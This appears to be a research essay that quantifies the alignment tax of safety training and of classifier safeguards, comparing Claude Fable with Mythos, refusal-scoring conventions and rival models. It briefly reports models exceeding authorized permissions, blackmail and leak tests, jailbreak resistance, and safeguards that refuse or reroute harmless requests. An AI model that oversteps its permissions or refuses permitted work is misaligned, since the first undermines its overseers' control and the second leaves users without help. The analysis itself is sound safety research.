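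All these results come from supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers note that they may not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning.

### Methods that report almost no tax

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax to mean that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Under that definition, no experiment could find a negative tax. The survey adds that methods for reducing the tax have still left a slight loss.

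There are now many such methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some that build better safety datasets and one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. This seems to conflict with the DirectRefusal result, in which the shortest reasoning did the most damage. But DirectRefusal and SafeChain differ in more than reasoning length, so a fair test would vary only that length and keep the questions and refusals the same.

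Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, build a matched comparison into every step of training. Their method trains on safety and reasoning examples together. At each step, it calculates a gradient for each kind, which gives the direction in which to change the network. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient, the tax of a step is the reasoning score after an update with g_r alone minus the score after an update with both. For a small step of size η, this is approximately

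−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩.

The inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the two gradients conflict, so the tax is then positive. In that case, the method replaces the safety gradient with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

which removes the part that works against reasoning. With g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.5, 1), for example, the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1). The first number, which would have undone some of the reasoning update, is now zero.

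The main results use a different baseline, the reasoning models before any of this training. Against those models, the average tax over five tests was −1.45 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.68 at 7 billion and −0.49 at 14 billion. Safety improved greatly, with the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rising from 44.0 to 92.8. But the finished models were also trained further on mathematics, programming and other subjects. A matched control would train on that reasoning data alone, and it might have improved more than the aligned models.

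The average also hides a large loss on one test. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.76 to 33.73, and small gains on three other tests offset less than half of that drop.

Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax as the larger of zero and S(s) − S(a), so it can never be negative. For the 7-billion-parameter model, applying this rule to the average score gives 0.68. Applying it to each test and then averaging gives 1.21, because gains count as zero and no longer offset the loss in programming. The rule can also produce a positive tax from noise alone. If alignment has no effect and the measured difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected tax is 2/√(2π), or about 0.8 points. Reporting the signed difference avoids both problems.

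*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes two other methods with capability losses near 1%. The first, null-space policy optimization, restricts safety training to changes that should not affect a chosen set of capabilities. Most benchmark scores fell by less than 1%, except in mathematics and programming. The second, low-rank adaptation, lets training change the network in only a few directions. Its losses stayed within 1%.

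Both methods are meant to preserve the starting model's abilities, so a loss near 1% is weak evidence of how much earlier alignment may have reduced them. The exceptions for mathematics and programming also call for caution because those are the abilities people most want from a reasoning model.

### Young's theory of the tax

Young explains these results with the geometric model from the previous section, in which safety and capability are directions and training can move the model at most a distance *B*. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the tax rate is

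τ = cos² α,

and the most safety that training can add without changing the capability is

B√(1 − τ).

The second formula follows from splitting the safety direction into two parts. One part, of length cos α, lies along the capability direction, so moving along it changes the capability. The other, of length sin α = √(1 − τ), is perpendicular to the capability direction, so moving along it leaves the capability unchanged.

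At an angle of 60°, cos α is 0.5, so τ is 0.25. A developer who keeps capability exactly where it was can then get a safety gain of √0.75 × B, or about 0.87B, which is about 13% less than the full gain B. At 90°, τ is zero and the full gain is available without changing capability. Null-space methods stay within the perpendicular part, which works well when τ is small.

"No cost" here means no loss compared with the reference model, the model at the start of alignment training. The theory therefore uses the same baseline as a before-and-after comparison. If earlier alignment had already lowered the reference model's capability, τ would not include that loss.

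The tax rate also doesn't show whether the tax is positive or negative, because squaring removes the sign. τ is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but training purely for safety raises capability by 0.5B at 60° and lowers it by 0.5B at 120°. Young says that when τ = 1, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. By the paper's equation, that is true only when the two directions are opposite. τ is also 1 when they are the same, and then safety and capability rise together.

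Each capability has its own angle to safety and its own rate, which could explain why one round of training damages some skills and spares others. If the capabilities are perpendicular to each other, their rates add. Two such capabilities, each at 60° to safety, give τ = 0.5, which leaves about 0.71B of safety that can be gained without reducing either capability.

The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap slightly. If their directions are random, *m* unrelated capabilities in a network with *d* dimensions add about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is only 0.024, and it shrinks as models grow. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may rely on the same understanding of readers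 as manipulation does.

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which networks represent safety and capabilities as directions. Experiments provide some support for this, particularly for refusal, but finer judgments, such as whether a chemistry question is homework or part of a plan to make something dangerous, may not fit a single direction. The theory also applies only to small changes to a model, since large ones could rotate the directions. Young acknowledges that the earlier experiments are not evidence for the theory, because many other theoretical models would fit their results. A better test would be to measure the angles before alignment, predict the loss on each task and compare the predictions with matched runs.

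### When the "base" is already aligned

Researchers often use the word "base" for a model that is already an assistant. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* describes its reference as "the initial pre-trained model prior to alignment" but uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already aligned.

Training these assistants on a full set of harmlessness comparisons lowered Qwen's average score on five general tests by 1.49 points and Llama's by 5.42. These drops measure the tax of only this further round of alignment. If Qwen's original alignment had lowered its average by 3 points (an invented figure), the total tax would be 4.49 points, but the measured tax would still be 1.49.

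Some papers use "base" for a model that has already had further training after pretraining. In Huang and colleagues' results, the "base model" is an assistant before reasoning training, and in Sun, Liu and colleagues' results, "Base" is a reasoning model before safety training. A reader can often recognize such a model by its full name, because developers usually add "Instruct" or "Chat" to the names of assistants.

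*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* includes a useful matched comparison between its data selection method, BALIGN, and random selection. BALIGN selects the 5% of preference pairs that it rates as least likely to disturb the model's other skills. With harmlessness data, this reduced the tax from 1.49 points to 0.13 for Qwen and from 5.42 to 0.93 for Llama, while a random 5% reduced it to 0.70 and 1.08. For Llama, nearly all of the reduction therefore came from using less data, and BALIGN's selection removed only another 0.15 points. Llama's accuracy at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one also improved more with BALIGN, rising by 10.82 points compared with 7.00 for the random sample.

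The researchers also sorted a preference dataset by a risk score, which is high when the model already strongly favors one of the two answers, then split it into five parts and trained Llama separately on each. Every run started from the same model and used the same amount of data, but the tax ranged from 0.08 points for the lowest-risk part to 3.48 for the highest. A matched run therefore measures the tax of a particular dataset, and a different set of safety examples could give a very different figure.

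### Alignment that begins in pretraining

The control run has to split off before the alignment work starts. If alignment begins during pretraining, a full comparison needs a second pretraining run. Few organizations can afford this for a large model, so the evidence comes mostly from small models.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their interventions included rewriting harmful passages to keep the useful facts while explaining the danger, and turning the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. In one set of experiments, they also tagged harmful text so the model could learn to recognize it. They introduced the interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth run used only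 safe text throughout.

The table shows the average score on seven capability tests and the score on one of them, the trivia quiz TriviaQA. The last column shows the alignment tax on the average score, with the safe-text run as the baseline.

| Start of interventions | Average | TriviaQA | Tax against safe text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 37.2 | 12.7 | −1.1 |
| After 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | −0.6 |
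| After 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | – |

Sam and colleagues conclude that the interventions do not meaningfully reduce capability and that starting them early may help slightly. The differences are small. The model that had the interventions from the start scored 8.0 points more in total across the seven tests than the safe-text model, but 6.7 of those points came from TriviaQA. The researchers attribute the gain to the quality of the rewritten text. Rewriting a harmful passage may also help by preserving facts that deleting it would lose.

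None of the four runs used the original text without any safety measures, so the comparison has no unaligned baseline. Removing harmful text is an alignment method, and it might have lowered the safe-text model's score. The tax of −1.1 suggests that rewriting harmful text reduces capability less than deleting it does, but both could still reduce it compared with ordinary pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the safe-text model was also the least safe of the four under the standard way of generating answers.

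O'Brien and colleagues also filtered pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), to build safeguards that are hard to remove from models with public weights. Sam and colleagues treat their safe-text run as equivalent to this approach, and they worry that removing all harmful content could reduce capability too much. Measuring that loss would require a control with the same architecture and settings, pretrained on the unfiltered text.

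Filtering makes the dataset smaller, so a developer also has to decide how long each run should be. The developer can add or repeat safe text until both runs have the same number of tokens, so that the tax reflects the change in content. If the filtered run is shorter, the tax also includes the effect of less training. Scores on the subjects the filter targets belong in a separate column, because the developer wants the model to lose that knowledge.

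Both models then need the same post-training. Sam and colleagues used one recipe for all their models, and it included safety examples, so comparing the finished assistants measures the marginal effect of the pretraining interventions when refusal training follows. A result at 1.7 billion parameters also might not hold for a much larger model. Bai and colleagues found that the same alignment training lowered the accuracy of small models and raised that of large ones, so even the sign of the tax might change.

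## The same model with its safeguards on and off

A developer can measure the effect of safeguards without training a second model, by running the same tests with the classifiers on and off. Because the weights are identical in both conditions, the developer has the actual control, *a₀*, which testers usually have to approximate. Apart from chance, any difference in scores comes from the safeguards.

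### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public in June 2026 but offers Mythos only to approved users. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

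Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted. Approved cyber defenders could use it without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

The arrangement is much the same in the current versions, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Developers whose programs call the model through its API have to set up the fallback themselves.

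### Five points on Terminal-Bench

For version 5.1, Anthropic published scores for both products on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Many involve science or engineering, such as simulating physics or speeding up code for graphics processors. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the alignment tax from the safeguards was 5.1 percentage points.

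The standard errors were about 1.6 to 2 points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

√(1.6² + 2²) ≈ 2.6 points.

The gap is therefore roughly two standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 10 points. This is reasonable evidence of a loss, but the interval is too wide to measure its size well.

The independence assumption isn't quite right. Mythos made 10 attempts at each task and Fable made 15, and the reported errors match a formula that treats every attempt as a separate pass or fail. But both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that neither can solve adds almost no noise to the difference. For these 66 tasks, the gap is probably more certain than the calculation suggests. It is less certain for terminal work in general, because 5.1 points amount to fewer than four tasks, and a handful of unlucky flags could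 account for the whole gap.

The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic has since improved the classifiers used in the test. According to company figures reported in the post, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards now block 60% fewer harmless requests, and its biology safeguards react to harmless questions 85% less often. The tax for today's users may therefore be smaller than 5.1 points.

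The tax depends on how often the safeguards intervene and how much each intervention costs. If they intervene on a fraction *f* of tasks, the unguarded model scores *U* on those tasks and the guarded product scores *R*, then

tax = f × (U − R).

Figures for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the test, allow a rough calculation. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes Anthropic's documents, lists 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88% for Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Spreading the 3.7-point tax over those attempts gives an average loss of about 18 points per fallback. Yet Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test, only 5.3 points below Mythos. Perhaps the classifiers fired on tasks where Mythos was unusually strong, or switching models partway through itself hurt performance. Noise could also explain part of the difference.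 If the true tax were 2 points, the average loss per fallback would be about 10 points.

The formula also implies that the tax grows when the main model improves and the fallback model doesn't. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports rounded scores of 42% for Fable 5 and 45% for Mythos 5, a tax of about 3 points. The tax for the next version is 5.1 points. The increase fits that pattern but is well within the noise. Fable 5 scored 44.5% on the public leaderboard, and comparing that with Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 would reduce the tax to about half a point.

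For version 5.2, Anthropic reports both scores on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Standard errors on this test were 3.5 to 4.5 points for earlier models, so the 0.7-point tax can't be distinguished from zero. Because the tests differ, this result also doesn't show that the safeguards lower performance less than they did in version 5.1.

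### How to score a refusal

Testers have to decide what to do when a classifier blocks a task. In Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 automatically took over from Fable 5 when this happened. The API returned a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent evaluators handled this after Fable 5 launched.

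Vals AI is a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks. Because Fable 5 often refused questions related to biology and cybersecurity, the company's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports results with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a failure. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, a fall from second place to 94th. The overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

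The 37.62-point difference on GPQA is between two scores for the guarded product, so it isn't an alignment tax. Measuring the tax would require a score for Mythos 5, which outsiders couldn't test. If Mythos 5 had scored 94% (an invented figure), the tax would be 0.8 points with the fallback and 38.4 without it. A different guess would change both taxes by the same amount, so the difference between them would stay the same. People who agree about the baseline could therefore still disagree about the tax, depending on whether they include the fallback.

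Both methods are valid, but each score applies to a different kind of customer. Someone using Fable in Anthropic's own application receives the Opus answer, so the fallback score describes that person's experience. A developer who calls the API without a fallback receives no answer and should count refusals as failures.

For Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results scored both ways, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models.

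| Test | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 | 1.02 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 | 0.84 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 | 0.96 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 5.99 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 | 12.21 |

Counting these tasks as failures can be harsh, because the fallback model may have done only a small part of the work. In ProgramBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. When teams of agents attempted it, the fallback model completed under 1% of all turns. Those turns were spread across 72% of episodes, all of which would have counted as failures.

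Anthropic's own scoring of safeguard interventions also varies by test. On OSWorld, which tests operating a desktop computer, Fable 5.1 received a zero for any task where the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, an Opus model finished the task instead. Averaging the alignment taxes from these tests would therefore combine scores that treat every intervention as a failure with scores that depend on how well Opus did.

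### Leaving out the rerouted tasks

Some evaluators score only the "untouched" tasks, which the main model completed without any fallback. This shows how well the model performs when it answers, but it can't measure the tax of the safeguards. Fable and Mythos use the same weights in the same way on an untouched task, so their expected scores are equal and the tax is zero by construction.

Comparing Fable's score on the tasks the classifiers left alone with Mythos's score on the full test would be worse, because the classifiers don't choose tasks at random and those they leave alone may be easier or harder than the rest. SRE Bench shows how much this can matter. (SRE normally stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) According to Vals AI, 195 of its 262 tasks involved a fallback. The published percentages correspond to 60 successes, of which Fable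 5.1 achieved 28 alone.

| Tasks on SRE Bench | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |
| With fallback | 32 of 195 | 16.4% |
| All, with fallback successes counted | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| All, with fallback tasks as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |

Fable 5.1 could thus score 42%, 23% or 11% on the same test. If Mythos 5.1 scored 35% on all 262 tasks (an invented figure), the tax would be about −7, 12 or 24 points. The −7 is misleading because it leaves out three-quarters of the tasks for Fable 5.1 but none for Mythos 5.1.

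We can't tell from these numbers alone why the success rate was lower on the tasks with a fallback. Those tasks may be harder, or the Opus models may be worse at them. Running Mythos on the same 195 tasks would answer the question, since its score on them is the *U* in the formula.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the tasks Fable handled alone (23.8%) as on the full set (24.0%), so the diverted tasks were probably not much harder in themselves. This makes the weaker fallback model a more likely cause of Fable's lower score on the diverted tasks.

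However, the reported figures don't fit together. The safeguards are said to have diverted about 35% of tasks, which would give an overall pass rate of

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 ≈ 21.0%.

The reported composite is 22.0%, which would require a diverted share of about 15% rather than 35%. The 35% share might include tasks that the classifiers flagged but the main model still mostly completed, or the evaluators might have weighted the tasks differently. If Mythos 5 would have passed 22.8% of every kind of task, the tax is 1.8 points using the 35% share and 0.8 points using the reported composite.

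### Benchmark questions and everyday use

How often Fable 5 falls back depends heavily on what people ask. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Fable fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and these were mostly science questions. Fable still ranked first with a score of 64.9. On GDPval-AA, the company's test of professional work, it fell back on only 2% of tasks.

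| Use of Fable 5 | Rate of fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 2% of tasks |
| Anthropic's users at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, in Anthropic's tests | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

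Benchmark designers favor hard technical questions because easy ones no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Most customers presumably ask for help with code, documents and ordinary problems much more often than with virology. A benchmark average can therefore overstate the tax on typical use, even if every score in it is accurate.

A better estimate weights each kind of task by how often people do it. Suppose the safeguards lower scores by 0.2 points on office work and 6 points on science. A benchmark split equally between the two gives a tax of 3.1 points. The tax is about 0.5 points for customers who spend 95% of their time on office work and 5% on science, and close to 6 points for a biologist.

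The biologist's case is easy to miss in Anthropic's figure of under 5%. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, and only 0.5% of other sessions did, the overall rate would be about 4.5%. Biologists would hardly ever reach the model they were paying for, though nearly everyone else would notice no difference. An average over all sessions is useful for judging the product as a whole, but a laboratory deciding whether to subscribe needs the rate for its own work.

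The intervention rate also depends on whether it is counted by session, task or token. A classifier has many chances to fire in a long session, so interventions can affect a large share of sessions but only a small share of the text, as in the ProgramBench runs. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens across its index. The 8% figure for Fable 5 counts tasks instead, so the two figures can't be compared directly and don't show that interventions halved.

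Fallback rates measured on user traffic are biased because people adapt. A researcher whose biology questions to Fable keep falling back to Opus may stop asking them, or may get access to Mythos through a verification program. Either would lower the measured rate without making the classifiers more accurate. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their questions stay the same.

### Costs outside the score

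Safeguards also use computing power and time. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the prices don't show how much. Anthropic may absorb the cost of running the classifiers or spread it across the price of both products. The cost part of the alignment tax, if calculated from prices, would be zero however much computing the classifiers used.

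A measure of the alignment tax should include the work that the safeguards interrupt. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. It reports that in the median case of this kind, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands. The user loses that progress if there is no fallback.

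Let a full answer from the main model cost 1 unit, and let the classifiers add *c* to every request. If a fraction *f* of requests are interrupted after the main model has spent *w*, and the fallback model then spends *r* to finish, the average cost is

c + (1 − f) + f × (w + r).

With invented values of 0.05 for *c* and *f*, 0.3 for *w* and 0.5 for *r*, the average per request is 1.04, or 4% more than an unguarded answer. If the product simply refuses, *r* is zero and the average falls to 1.015, but only 95% of requests get an answer, so the average per answer is about 1.07. Developers who report classifier overhead should therefore give it per completed task as well as per request.

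Some safety measures apply to both products, so comparing the two doesn't capture their effects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on this class of models for 30 days, to detect complex attacks and reduce false alarms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to expose its private questions. The rule made the model unusable for the foundation, but it also covered Mythos 5, so a comparison of the two products would show no tax from it.

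### What Mythos still contains

The summary of Anthropic's document on version 5.1 says that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, but a later passage on testing says that it has "no safeguards". "More permissive" is right for the product that customers use. When version 5.1 came out, Anthropic was relaxing the life-science safeguards for approved users and planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the current pair.

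"No safeguards" is probably a fair description of the laboratory tests if it refers only to the classifiers. On OfficeQA, a test of finding and calculating figures from old government documents, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on an internal system without the classifiers. In explaining the Terminal-Bench gap, Anthropic also mentions only interventions on Fable's side. If some classifiers remained active for Mythos, they would have lowered the baseline and made the tax look too small. A developer publishing such a comparison should list which classifiers were on in each run.

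Mythos had the same post-training as Fable, so it isn't an unaligned model even with every classifier off. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench is therefore the tax of the safeguards alone.

Measuring the tax of harmlessness training as well would require a helpful-only version of the same model. If that version scored 62% on Terminal-Bench (an invented figure), harmlessness training would account for 1.1 points of the 6.2-point total tax and the safeguards for the other 5.1.

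The safeguards can also make a product slightly less aligned by some measures. In a passage of the 5.1 document that paddo quotes, Anthropic reports that Fable with its fallbacks scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos alone, because the weaker Opus models it falls back to answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

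## A competitor's product as baseline

Most people who find Fable too restrictive can't get access to Mythos, but they can switch to a product from OpenAI or Google, or download a model and run it themselves. When a company wants to know whether alignment will make it lose users, revenue or influence, the right baseline is the product those users would choose instead.

Leike's argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers will leave for a less aligned rival assumes that the competitors have roughly equal pretrained models. A gap between two finished products would then come mostly from what each company did after pretraining. In practice, the pretrained models differ, often by more than any plausible alignment tax.

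### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

Fewer people adopted DALL·E 2 than its less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Leike gives this as an example of a performance tax in a competitive market, but adds that it is "only correlation". Unlike the other two, Stable Diffusion was free to download and run, and many hobbyists would probably have preferred a free model even if all three products had been equally restricted.

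A company could get better evidence by loosening one restriction, keeping the model and the price the same, and seeing whether usage rises. This test would still miss people who had already left and never came back.

### What else differs between two products

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 lowered its Terminal-Bench score by about 5 points. Other differences between products can easily be that large, as Anthropic's figures for its own models show:

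- **Release date.** Fable 5.1 scored 13.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than Fable 5, which came out about three months earlier.
- **Tools.** On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with web search and the ability to run code.
- **Computing per task.** On CursorBench, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium reasoning effort and 73.4% at maximum effort.
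- **Training data.** Mythos 5.1 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points on mathematics problems taken from papers posted in June 2026. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Mythos had seen some of those papers in training.

Model size also affects benchmark scores. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo scored 13.9 points higher than the one-billion-parameter version on HellaSwag, the common-sense test.

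A customer might well switch to a competitor's model because it costs less, even when the two models score equally. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5 on an index of programming tests at less than half the cost per task. Both models had the same list price per token, but Astra used far fewer tokens. Fable 5 therefore had a performance tax of about zero and a cost tax of more than 100% relative to Astra on this index. However, nothing in these figures links Fable 5's extra tokens to alignment.

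### Fable 5.1 against GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's document on version 5.1 includes scores for Sol, mostly taken from OpenAI's publications or public leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Sol scored 37.3%. With Sol as the baseline, Fable's alignment tax is

37.3 − 55.8 = −18.5 points.

Mythos scored 60.9%, so Fable's 18.5-point lead over Sol combines a 23.6-point lead from the model Fable shares with Mythos and a 5.1-point loss from the safeguards. Comparing Fable only with Sol hides that loss completely and could make the 18.5 points look like a gain from alignment.

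The two models also used different agent software, the program that lets a model run commands and see the results. Fable used Anthropic's Claude Code and Sol used OpenAI's Codex CLI. This probably explains only part of the gap. Anthropic found that the choice of agent software matters less in version 4.0 of the test than it did before. Fable also led on two tests where both models used the same software, CursorBench and FrontierSWE v2. The latter is a set of 34 engineering and research tasks on which the best models often work for close to 20 hours.

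| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4 | 52.6 | −30.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (score × 100) | 32 | 57 | −25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 55.8 | −18.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 64.6 | 81.2 | −16.6 |
| CursorBench, maximum effort | 67.2 | 73.4 | −6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 92.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 |

Anthropic gives one ARC-AGI-2 score for Fable and Mythos together. The positive figure on that benchmark is no better evidence about alignment than the negative ones, because Sol might just be better at puzzles.

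The scores still help answer the question about customers. In early September, a programmer choosing between these two models had little reason to leave Fable because of its safeguards, since Fable scored higher even with them on. Fable could also be cheaper. On CursorBench, Fable at medium effort scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for $5.69.

### Rivals have alignment taxes too

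A rival product is rarely an unaligned system. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model" in *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A company that switches its baseline from Sol to Astra therefore changes the baseline's alignment as well as its capability.

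Let *a* be a company's product and *b* its rival's, and let *a₀* and *b₀* be the same products with the alignment work left out. The measured tax is then

S(b) − S(a) = [S(b₀) − S(a₀)] + [S(a₀) − S(a)] − [S(b₀) − S(b)].

The first bracket is the difference in underlying capability. The other two are the company's own tax and its rival's. On Leike's level playing field, the first bracket is zero, so the comparison gives only the difference between the two taxes. If alignment lowers the company's score by 5 points and its rival's by 4, the measured tax is 1 point. If it lowers both scores by 5, the measured tax is zero, even though both products are weaker than they could have been.

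Leaving out the alignment tax that competitors share is a defect when measuring how much alignment costs, but not when predicting whether customers will leave, because a company loses no competitive ground from a tax that all its rivals bear. Leike makes the related point that companies in a very competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. Such standards would bring the tax measured against a competitor's product close to zero, and a regulator who looked only at that number might conclude that the standards cost nothing.

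### Open-weight models

The least restricted rivals are usually open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most have had some safety training, but users can train the refusals away, and the developer can't stop people who run the model on their own computers from turning off a classifier. If an open model were nearly as good as Fable, dissatisfied customers could switch to it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. He took an open model's score on an index of capability tests and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

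Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, so its tax against Kimi was −31 points. This indicates how much performance Fable 5.2 could have lost before an open model caught up with it, but doesn't measure how much it lost to alignment. The lag similarly indicates how long a release could have been delayed. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so Anthropic could have spent about two more months on safety and still have released Fable 5.1 before an open model matched it. Anthropic had no such margin over OpenAI, which had Astra ready within days.

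Other estimates of the lag vary with the test:

- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones.

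The last result suggests that public tests may make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can train for the tests. A company that relied on public scores might overestimate how many customers it would lose.

It might also underestimate the risk among customers whose work triggers the safeguards. When Fable 5.2 sends a biologist's question to Opus 5, the open model only has to beat Opus 5, or nothing at all if the product refuses, so the 31-point lead is irrelevant to that biologist. Open models' lower prices narrow the margin further. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 60% of the price.

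### Looking for a tax across many companies

A researcher might hope to average out the many differences between any two products by comparing dozens of models. If safety reduces capability, safer models should tend to be less capable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, collected data that can test this. They used MMLU and GPQA to measure the capability of 41 models from 12 organizations. They also measured how often the models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

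Six organizations had at least four models each. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and safety within each one. A positive number means that the organization's more capable models tended to be safer.

| Organization | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
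| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

The signs vary and the averages are near zero, so the data neither show a general trade-off nor rule one out. Four models would fall in exactly reverse order by chance once in 24 times, so even Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence. The models within each organization also differ in size and age. If newer models are trained with more compute and also get better safety training, capability and safety will rise together even if the safety training reduces capability.

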